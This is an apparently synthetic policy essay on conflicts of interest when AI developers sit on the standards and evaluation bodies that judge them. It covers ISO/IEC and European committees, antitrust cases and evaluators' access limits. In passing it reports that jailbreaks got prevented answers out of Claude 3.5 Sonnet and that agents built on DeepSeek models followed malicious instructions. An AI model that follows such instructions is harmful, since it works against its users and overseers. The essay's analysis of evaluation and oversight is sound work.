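# Conflicts of interest in international AI standards and evaluation bodies whose members are regulated developers

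## Standards bodies, evaluators and the conflict of interest

A conflict of interest exists when a person or organisation stands to gain or lose from a judgement it ought to make impartially. The governance of advanced AI has a built-in conflict of interest because several of the bodies that write safety requirements for AI models, or test the models, have as members the companies whose models they would have to judge. In 2026, the companies proposed more such bodies.

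Suppose an AI company belongs to a standards body that bars its members from releasing any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. Testers find that the company's newest model can do this. The company disputes the test, has already promised the model to customers, and pays part of the testers' salaries. The other members are competitors whose own models are due for the same test in a few months. Someone must decide whether the result counts as a failure, who is told about it, and what happens to the company if it releases the model anyway.

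### The terms

The company in this example is a *regulated developer*, meaning that it builds advanced AI models and is subject to the rules or tests of the body in question. A *standards body* is an organisation that writes agreed technical or management requirements. The usual definition of a standard comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, quotes it as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, to achieve the best possible order in a field. A note to the definition, reprinted by the Croatian standards institute HZN, adds that standards should be based on science, technology and experience and should benefit the community.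 The definition does not specify who sits in the recognised body or how strict the rules must be.

Consensus, in the same vocabulary, is general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". It need not be unanimous. ISO/IEC (2026), in the rules for their own committees, leave each committee's leadership to judge whether an objection is sustained and whether it comes from an important part of the concerned interests, and they warn that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". Elsewhere, "consensus" means a much stricter rule, under which one member's objection stops the decision.

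People who write standards treat an interest as a qualification. A witness told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that everybody on a standards committee must have a direct interest and represent a constituency, and that the organisers' job is to balance the interests. This is a sensible way to write a rule, because the people bound by it know things about it that nobody else does, but it is a bad way to choose who judges compliance. Much of the trouble with AI bodies comes from having the same members do both.

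An *evaluation body* tests models or audits developers and reports what it finds. To *flag* a deployment or a member is to tell the public or the other members that it fails the standard. A *sanction* is a penalty for that failure, such as a fine, suspension, expulsion or loss of market access. Some bodies may be able to flag but not sanction, though a flag alone can still hurt a developer if customers or governments act on it.

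The main types of organisation working on AI are formal standards organisations such as ISO and IEC, government institutes such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and industry associations such as the Frontier Model Forum. Governments and companies also sign joint declarations. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

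### A person, a company, a government

The best-developed rules on conflicts of interest are about individuals. The OECD's guidelines for public officials (2003) say that an official has a conflict when they have private interests that "could improperly influence" how they do their job. A conflict can also be only apparent, or it can be potential, meaning that it would arise if the official took on a certain task. Once the interest has improperly influenced a decision, the OECD calls it misconduct or even corruption rather than a conflict of interest. Saying that a developer's employee on a safety committee has a conflict therefore doesn't accuse them of wrongdoing.

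Such an employee can have a conflict of interest even if they own no shares and expect no bonus. The Victorian Public Sector Commission's *Definition*, written for public servants in the Australian state, calls this a "conflict of duty", in which a person's public duties conflict with their duty to another organisation. For example, in September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI's business, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and its safety committee. Christiano also works for CAISI, which tests leading companies' models, and is to recuse himself from government work that concerns OpenAI, including model evaluations.

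Many of the people who know enough to audit a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable models, hold equity in one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company under audit and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) goes further and would exclude any evaluator who holds such equity or whose immediate family does. Neither proposal excludes everyone who has worked in the industry, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) calls such a blanket exclusion probably impractical and undesirable.

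Recusal works for a person because someone else can take their place. It does much less about a company's conflict of interest. If the company's employee sits out a decision, the company still pays dues to the body, holds the model and the logs, and can resign its membership. The remaining members are not neutral either. A competitor has a reason to be harsh, because it gains when a rival's release is delayed, and a reason to be lenient, because the body may later treat other members the same way. Which motive prevails probably varies from case to case, and neither has much to do with whether the model is safe.

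Governments also have a conflict of interest when the company being evaluated is a national champion. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that governments regulate companies on which they also depend for their operations and sometimes for investments and taxes. Governments may also come to own part of these companies. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has proposed giving the US government a 5% stake, worth roughly $42.6 billion, under an arrangement in which the government would hold equal stakes in the other leading American developers. Critics cited in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) warn that the government would then be both shareholder and regulator. If it were also a member of an international evaluation body, it would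 have a say in whether a company it partly owned had failed a safety test.

### Five steps from rule to consequence

Holding a company to a rule requires someone to write the rule, test the model, turn the results into a finding, publish the finding and impose a consequence. A member developer can gain something at each step.

A developer that helps draft a standard can set the threshold at a level its own model already meets, leave out the hazard its model handles worst, or have a clause say "consider" where others wanted "prevent". It can also push for a rule so expensive to meet that smaller rivals drop out. Defenders of standards can point to a good record. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) cites building codes and TCP/IP, the internet's core protocol.

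Roberts and Ziosi distinguish standards that make things fit together from standards that limit harm to outsiders. Railway companies all lose if their gauges differ, so they all want a gauge standard that works. When the harm falls on others, companies typically need pressure from regulators, customers or concern for their own reputation before they adopt a standard. AI safety standards are of this second kind, so TCP/IP, which is of the first, is weak evidence for how strictly developers would write them. Building codes, which public authorities enforce, are a better precedent.

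In testing, developers gain by controlling which version the testers see, for how long and with which logs, and who the testers are. Kalkar and colleagues find that frontier companies now largely dictate all of this, as well as who pays and how people interpret the results. They compare the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and went to another agency if the first didn't give them the top grade.

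Making a finding takes judgment, because test results rarely read "pass" or "fail". A member can argue that the result is inconclusive, that the test was badly built, or that the company has since replaced the model. Some of these arguments will be right. Kalkar and colleagues themselves hold that a finding should apply only to the version and uses that the evaluators examined, and that no reliable method yet exists for some questions. When the science of testing is weaker, an interested party has more room to contest a result, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it is doing so in good faith.

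A developer benefits most from keeping an unfavourable finding quiet in the weeks around a release, so even a delay in publication can help it. Developers do have legitimate reasons to ask for advance notice and review, since a report may contain trade secrets or other sensitive details. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges this but warns that overly restrictive terms could delay disclosure or discourage evaluators from raising concerns. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a rule for the records that companies would keep of their own decisions, under which a company could keep a record's content secret but not its existence. If an evaluation body applied the same rule to its findings, the public could learn that a model had failed without learning how to exploit the failure.

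**Imposing a consequence.** A member gains by avoiding a fine, suspension or delay, and at present it seldom has to fight for this. *Who Can Say No?* describes outsiders at most laboratories as able to ask, warn or publish, but not to stop anything. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), published in April, goes too far, at least where a state is concerned, in claiming that no institution can compel a frontier laboratory to modify, delay or withdraw a deployment. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled access to its most advanced models to comply with a US export control directive, and by Avcioglu's account it got clearance to restore them only after it had addressed policymakers' safety concerns. The government's power to do this came from export law, and no body that developers had joined by choice played a part.

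A developer that has weakened a rule during drafting will pass the test based on it, so it has no need to influence later steps, for example by blocking a finding. A body's record of no flags or sanctions is therefore hard to interpret, because its members may be careful or the rule may require little of them.

Kalkar and colleagues would separate the roles. One body would set the requirements, independent evaluators would test, an oversight body that does no testing itwould decide who may evaluate, and a fund that neither companies nor evaluators control would pay for the work. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that different parties already hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, but that no structure connects them. The two diagnoses are compatible, but a reformer who acts only on the call for separation could end up with independent evaluators whose findings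 nobody has to act on.

### Whether developers belong inside

Evaluating a model takes time, money, data, logs and access to the model, and developers hold most of these, along with much of the computing power. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) values outside evaluators for their freedom from commercial ties to developers, but acknowledges that they need developers' permission to assess the models and access to them. Government testers may not be able to do this work instead. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that industry insiders doubt CAISI has the expertise and funding to examine the newest systems. The insiders have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it may still be true.

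Developers can also decline to take part in standards bodies. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and the company holds that each firm should answer for its own products. Several of the 50 standards experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that OpenAI and some other advanced AI companies were largely absent from formal standards work because they had no tradition of taking part and little to gain by it. Strict rules have no effect if developers don't join the body that sets them, while a body that starts with loose rules may tighten them later. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision began as an agreement among the supervised and that statute made it binding only later. They collected 50 older control mechanisms, from the football referee to the stock exchange's trading halt, and found that nearly all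 began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. These examples are encouraging, but the list leans towards mechanisms that lasted, so we cannot tell from it how many voluntary arrangements stayed voluntary.

The case against membership is that a member can use the five steps to do such things as weaken the rule, withhold the evidence or block the finding. Even if no member ever does, a developer can use the body's reputation by citing its seat as proof of good conduct. Brookings makes a related criticism of standards that cover only technical matters, which it argues appear to provide accountability but don't.

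These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different steps. A developer's knowledge is a reason to include its engineers when the body drafts a rule or designs a test, but hardly a reason to give the company a vote on whether its own model failed, since it can submit evidence and objections without one. Developers keep a role in the later steps because they are free to refuse to join, so a company can demand a say over findings and sanctions as a condition of membership.

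Laws can limit developers' ability to avoid audits by declining to join a membership body. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits by independent third parties, whether or not they belong to such a body. California passed a law in September 2026 under which the state designates qualified evaluators, but it doesn't require developers to use them. Kalkar and colleagues cite both laws.

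Brookings recommends that the G7 governments accept the developers' offer to share in standard-setting, provided that government and civil society take part and the resulting standards are enforceable. Brookings has an interest of its own, since Google and Meta are among its donors, as the article discloses at the end.

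## Who writes AI standards and how votes are counted

Developers, governments and civil society groups already write standards together in the formal standards organisations. In most of these, countries vote through their national standards institutes, and companies have no vote. Companies take part by placing employees on the committees that decide how each country votes, and by sending experts to the groups that draft the text.

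### One standard, written twice

One example of the process is the standard on how a company should manage its AI work, including responsibilities, records and checks. An international committee published one version in 2023. The EU judged it unsuitable for the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and a European committee wrote another.

The international committee is SC 42, the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, which ISO and IEC run jointly. Its members are national institutes such as DIN in Germany and BSI in Britain. Roberts and Ziosi count 45 participating countries and 25 observers. A national institute, the committee's secretariat or one of a few other recognised bodies can propose a new standard. The participating countries vote on whether to start work on it, and at least five must promise to supply experts.

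Those experts form a working group, whose convenor decides when they have reached consensus on a text. The draft then goes to the countries for comments, which the experts have to answer. Finally, each country gets one vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions are not counted. If 45 countries voted for or against a draft, twelve votes against would be enough to block it.

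No single country, let alone a company, can block a standard at that stage. A company that dislikes a clause does better to change it during drafting, when few people are involved. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes an officer on one national AI committee who thought that at most five people actually write the standards. The editor of ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, worked for Microsoft.

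In Europe the process starts with a request from the European Commission, the EU's executive. For the AI Act, the Commission sent its request to two organisations, CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI is JTC 21. An expert who sat on both committees said that American technology companies pushed JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001. There is a reasonable case for this, because a company that sells worldwide would rather meet one standard than two.

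The European Commission ruled out the international text because ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act defines it as risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies could have weighed profit against human rights under the international definition. Nobody in SC 42 had challenged that definition until JTC 21 had to read it as part of a law.

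The dispute held up the European work for more than a year. JTC 21 then went through the international text line by line and kept the parts that fitted. In October 2025 it sent its draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), to the national institutes for public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment at this stage without joining the national institute, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). But reading the draft can cost money, as the German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), had a list price from €149.80.

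After the enquiry, the national institutes held a formal vote, in which larger countries' votes carry more weight. CEN and CENELEC adopted the text as EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard entered into force on 14 October, when the EU's Official Journal published the Commission's decision to recognise it.

Europe usually adopts far more of the international text. By the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards were direct adoptions from ISO, and 81% of CENELEC's came from IEC. More than a third of the standards being developed in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. In six out of seven cases where Corporate Europe Observatory could find the editor of the international text, the editor represented a company.

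### Seats in several countries

A company with offices in several EU countries can join each country's national institute and ask to be part of its delegation. In countries where it has no office, it can pay a consultant, who doesn't have to declare publicly whose interest they represent. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made much the same point, which looked like consensus until "you realise they all have the same line manager".

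That anecdote is anonymous and comes from a campaign group, but people whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed for their academic study described the same practice in ISO and IEC and connected it to the voting rule. If every country has one vote, a company that can persuade six national committees wins more votes than one that dominates only the largest.

Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations to JTC 21, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. One was Ireland's, whose standards institute co-hosted a plenary meeting with Microsoft at the company's Dublin office in February 2024. The rules require a head of delegation to present the position the national committee agreed on, but the head chooses how hard to argue for it and usually had a strong influence on it.

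The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, admits companies in their own name as "Sector Members". They can submit proposals and join the study groups that draft its standards, but only member states decide on texts with regulatory or policy implications. This gives companies more formal standing than they have at ISO, but it also makes their involvement easier to see, because a company such as Huawei submits proposals under its own name. The ITU has so far mattered little for the safety of advanced models, since its AI standards mostly concern the use of AI in communication networks.

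The EU has tried to limit direct company votes. Besides CEN and CENELEC, it recognises ETSI, a telecommunications standards organisation whose member companies could vote on standards. In 2022 the EU amended the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the basic law on European standards. Now, when the Commission requests a standard, only representatives of the national institutes may decide whether to accept the request, open the work items it needs, and adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard. According to EUbusiness, the Commission argued that national institutes are best placed to consult all interests in a balanced way and with respect for EU values.

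The amendment changed little for AI standards. CEN and CENELEC already voted by country, and the Commission had left ETSI out of its request for AI standards, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. A company that has lost its vote in ETSI can still send staff to the national committees, and the amendment does not limit how many seats it holds on them.

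The 2022 rule is still in force, but the Commission proposed a new regulation in October 2026. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) reports that the proposal would largely keep the existing structure. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that it would also put stronger duties on standards bodies to include civil society, academia and small firms, and let other standards organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. AI safety could easily count as both. If the final conditions admit industry consortia, companies may get back some of the direct influence they lost in 2022. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, still have to agree to the proposal.

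### Counting the people in the room

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of who sits on JTC 21, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled one. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added others if posts clearly described them as involved, and filled gaps from sources such as conference profiles. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each, Amazon had two and Google had at least one.

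This list is partial. The Commission put the committee's size at more than 200 experts, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) put it at more than 300, so the sample may cover less than half. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think that some groups advertise their membership more than others. That seems too confident, because a consultant looking for clients has more reason to mention JTC 21 on LinkedIn than a civil servant does.

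A later count had the opposite result. In March 2025, a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire, and the Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission's summary includes neither a response rate nor a definition of "independent".

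How consultants are classified may explain much of the disagreement between the two counts. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample are treated as independent, the companies' share drops from 55% to 38%, and the counts no longer contradict each other. A consultant's independence depends on who is paying, which can't be determined from either count.

The Commission has defended the companies' place on the committee. In January 2025 it accepted that industry was the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. In 2026 it added that companies are the main users of the standards and supply expertise that nobody else has. These reasons justify including companies in drafting, but they respond less well to the complaint that a few very large companies hold many of the seats, because a committee could have plenty of industry expertise without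 several people from the same firm.

The national committees provide better evidence because they decide the votes and some publish their membership lists. More than half of the French AI committee's members came from industry and 4% from civil society. In Britain, over half of the 89 members came from industry and two came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members were from industry, and the electronics company Philips had more branches on the committee than there were civil society organisations.

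Headcounts also don't measure how much time participants can give to standards work. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five. Another thought that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

EU law guarantees weaker groups a place in the process through four EU-funded organisations, which represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests. The small-business organisation chairs the working group that produced EN 18286, and the consumer organisation, ANEC, contributed to the text from the beginning. The four organisations apparently argue their case with some success, but they cannot vote on the final draft.

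None of these figures measures whether company staff weakened a standard. The nearest thing to evidence that they did is the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, in which an industry-heavy committee left a convenient definition unchanged and a public authority rejected it.

### What a standard does in law

An ISO standard is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. A *harmonised standard*, which the Commission requests and then recognises in the Official Journal, has more force. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities must treat the company as complying with the matching part of the law unless someone shows otherwise. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, confirms that EN 18286 now has this effect for Article 17 of the AI Act, which covers quality management. A company may comply another way, but then it has to show that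 it meets the law's requirements.

Article 17 applies to high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. For most of these, the developer carries out the conformity assessment itself. A developer can therefore help write the standard, apply it to its own product and declare the product compliant. The first of these duties will start on 2 December 2027, after a postponement that Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* attributes partly to the wait for standards.

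The main safeguard is that the Commission reviews each standard before recognising it. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts and found problems with their scope, structure and level of detail. The Commission also decided to do the final reviews in-house. It had previously paid the consultancy EY, which had people on JTC 21, to assess draft standards. The Commission can refuse a standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to one later. But the Commission says it has no power over a standard's technical content as long as the text meets the law's requirements, so a standard that is lenient within those limits would probably pass.

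The Commission's request to JTC 21 does not cover general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. The EU used a *code of practice* for these instead. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and they wrote the drafts. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part, and 430 sent submissions. The chairs also held workshops for model developers, which other participants did not attend.

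Corporate Europe Observatory predicted in early 2025 that the developers would do most of the work, which overstated their role because the chairs kept control of the text. Its later critique, *Coded for Privileged Access*, makes a stronger complaint about access. A developer that meets the drafters in a small group can argue that a clause is unworkable without anyone who holds a different view there to question it. Even so, this arrangement created less of a conflict of interest than the one in SC 42, where a developer's employee could edit the standard.

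The final version of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appeared in July 2025. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which the AI Office enforces, but it does not give them a presumption of conformity. That presumption would require a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, and JTC 21 has not received a request to write one.

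### Two lawsuits over standards committees

SC 42 and JTC 21 write documents but do not examine models, decide whether a company has met a standard, or order anyone to stop a release. A member's conflict of interest can do much more damage when a standards committee rules on products, even informally, as happened in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1982.

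The society, ASME, publishes a boiler safety code that most American states had written into law. Part of the code covered devices that cut off the fuel when a boiler's water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. In 1971, Hydrolevel, a small rival that sold a version with a time delay, won over an important customer.

A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, and together they wrote a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, which the company then sent. ASME's staff passed the letter to the subcommittee's chairman, who was allowed to answer without consulting the other members. He drafted a reply that implied the delay was unsafe, and ASME sent it on its letterhead. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then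 showed the reply to Hydrolevel's customers.

Hydrolevel found out and asked for a correction. By then, the subcommittee member from McDonnell & Miller had become its chairman. He withdrew from the subcommittee's decision on the complaint but helped write a crucial sentence of the reply, and the reply left much of the harm in place. Hydrolevel sued under antitrust law. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that ASME was liable for what its volunteers had done with its apparent authority, even though ASME had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The majority reasoned that an association will do more to prevent such abuses if it has to pay for them.

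*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the abuse of an open vote. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the electrical code that many American governments adopt as law. The code approved steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. A subsidiary of Indian Head made plastic conduit and proposed that the code allow it too. One of the association's expert panels agreed, so the proposal then needed only a majority vote at the 1980 annual meeting.

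Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, planned with other steel companies to fill the meeting with their own voters. They signed up 230 people as new members. Allied Tube recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that sold no electrical products. The companies paid more than $100,000 in fees and expenses and directed their voters by walkie-talkie. The proposal lost 394 to 390. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel companies had circumvented the rules without breaking them.

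A jury awarded damages, and Allied Tube argued that it had only been lobbying, which American antitrust law protects when the target is a government. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two, because the association was a private body whose members included competitors with money at stake, and Allied Tube had voted on its decision. The Court did not treat the association as a legislature, even though governments would probably adopt its code.

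Packing ISO in the same way would be harder, because individuals have no vote there and a company would need to win over committees in many countries. But sending staff to several national committees isn't unlawful in itself, and a company can do it openly for years. The two judgments are also American. Under them, a standards body and its members are liable for damage to a competitor. This doesn't cover the most common worry about AI standards, which is that competitors will agree on a weak rule and the public will bear the risk.

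### The conflict rules and their gaps

Under the ISO/IEC directives, a committee's chair must act in an international capacity and cannot also serve as a national delegate to that committee. Working-group experts serve in a personal capacity. These rules are meant to free people from their country's instructions but do little to free them from their employer's. In early 2025 the chair of SC 42 was a vice-president in Huawei's research arm.

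American standards bodies give more weight to economic interests. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards developers, has long used a test of balance under which no single interest category should hold more than a third of the seats on a body writing safety standards. On Corporate Europe Observatory's numbers, JTC 21 would fail that test if all companies counted as one category, even without the consultants. In practice it might pass, because companies that buy AI and companies that sell it can count as different interests.

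Under the CEN and CENELEC code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal who else took part, or whom those people work for, without their consent. Even the committee's internal list gives only the national institute that appointed each expert.

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission refused, saying that such a declaration would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is true, but the Commission could ask people to name their employers and clients without excluding anyone. Its only reply about publishing the committee's membership was that someone would have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC, which rests largely on selling standards. A list of names seems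 unlikely to reduce those sales.

The complaint went to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open and suggested how. The decision did not change the code of conduct.

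### What the committees should leave to others

Roberts and Ziosi also asked their interviewees what such bodies can usefully do about advanced AI. They chose interviewees from as many sides as they could because people who write standards have an interest in more standards being written. The interviewees included people who write standards, people in rival consortia, and people in government and business who use the standards. Their test case was bias in large language models, which they don't claim represents every AI problem.

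Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal standards bodies should stick to "trailing-edge" matters, where practice has settled, such as risk management and company procedures. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop, and by then the models it was written for will have been replaced. ISO has faster procedures, but these get less scrutiny and make it easier for companies to capture the result. Roberts and Ziosi would leave "leading-edge" work, such as detailed methods for testing new models, to industry consortia and government AI safety institutes, and have the standards bodies partner with them.

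Roberts and Ziosi's argument about speed is convincing, and AI development has become faster since they made it. But this division of labour would reduce independence. The rule that matters most to a developer is the test its next model has to pass, and that test would move from committees where countries vote to bodies that, as Roberts and Ziosi observe, work more closely with the companies.

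## How evaluators depend on the developers they test

Roberts and Ziosi would leave the testing of new models to government institutes and industry consortia, but testers can do little without the developer's help. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the company keeps the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) on its own servers. An evaluator therefore has to get access from the company it is judging. It also needs money, staff who understand the technology, time to test before the release and the right to publish, and the developer often has a say in these too.

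### Government institutes that test by invitation

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models for dangerous capabilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The British government wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any model as safe and would take no responsibility for companies' release decisions. Companies take part voluntarily. Leading developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet given the institute that access.

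The institute said in 2024 that it would publish selected results and hold back proprietary or security-sensitive material. This policy doesn't give developers a formal right to edit reports, but a company can argue that an awkward detail is proprietary, and the institute has a reason to listen because it will want to test the company's next model.

CAISI, the American counterpart, began as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The agreements were voluntary, and the announcement left open whether a company could review or redact a report. The government kept this voluntary basis when it renamed the institute in 2025. CAISI's mandate covers evaluating capabilities that matter for national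 security but not certifying models as safe.

The two institutes published their first joint evaluation in November 2024, on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, drew out "answers that should have been prevented". This shows that an institute that tests by invitation can publish results that reflect badly on a developer. The result was fairly mild, though, because researchers had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models. It would be harder to publish a finding that one company's model was too dangerous to release while its competitors' models were not.

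Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which nine countries and the EU launched in 2024 under another name. Its members develop shared methods and run joint tests, but the network can't make a company hand over a model and doesn't certify models. Its first joint test used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and test without the developer's permission.

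In September 2025 CAISI published a harsh evaluation of open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could test without the company's cooperation. CAISI found that agents built on one of the models were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. DeepSeek's safeguards may have been worse, and the US government had its own reasons to criticise a Chinese rival, so the evaluation is weak evidence that CAISI is tougher when it doesn't need the developer's cooperation.

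### Access and time

Limits on access distort findings mostly through omission. A developer can show testers the model but not the text it produces while reasoning, or the version it sells but not the stronger one its own staff use. Kalkar and colleagues quote a description of such an evaluation as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them".

An evaluator's conclusion can reverse depending on which models it tests. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace, but the internal models made that argument untenable. An honest evaluator with access only to released products could therefore have told the public that little had changed.

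Companies can give more access when they want to. METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a single report. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR could read the models' reasoning and see non-public evidence about how well the companies control their AI agents. Each company got a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control.

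Kalkar and colleagues also report complaints that developers demand very fast results. Tight deadlines tend to favour the developer, even if it sets them because of pressure from competitors and not to influence the result. Testers with less time will find fewer jailbreaks. If they fail to get a model to carry out a cyberattack in three days, the model may be incapable of it, or they may have needed a fourth day. The British and American institutes called their findings on Claude preliminary, partly because they had tested it for only a limited period.

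The hope of future access can also influence an evaluator. Even without a threat, an evaluator can infer that a developer may end a voluntary arrangement after an embarrassing report.

### Money and staff

METR avoids the most obvious financial conflict. It runs on donations and accepts no payment for evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months.

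AI companies give METR free tokens, the units in which they measure and charge for model use. METR uses the tokens and its access to models for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would make all of that work harder. With $71 million, METR could presumably buy a lot of tokens for public models, but not access to models that aren't for sale.

Commercial evaluators have a conflict of interest because they want repeat business. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one whose staff work inside the developer. Kalkar and colleagues classify Anthropic's deal with Accenture as an evaluation that the developer commissions and pays for. They argue that evaluators should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, and cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred American financial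 auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients. Without such a rule, a consultancy paid a fixed fee for an evaluation would still have a conflict, because it could hope for a larger contract elsewhere in the same company.

People also move between developers and evaluators. METR (2025) reported hiring an economist from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Former lab employees know which logs exist and which claims to distrust, but evaluators who hope to work at a lab later have a reason not to antagonize it.

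Recusal can deal with a shareholding or a job offer, but it is less useful against shared assumptions. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the companies' employees, who often know one another and think about AI risk in similar ways. Even honest evaluators could therefore miss a hazard that nobody in their circle worries about.

Companies also worry about staff movement because evaluators could take secrets to competitors. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes two measures under discussion. Lab employees would watch embedded evaluators as they work, and an evaluator embedded at one lab could not work at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets but also shrink an already small supply of evaluators and make each one more dependent on a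 single company.

### The right to publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports. The Indian Express reports that Reuters saw one existing contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company can decide what counts as confidential, that clause lets it block findings without a general right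 to approve reports.

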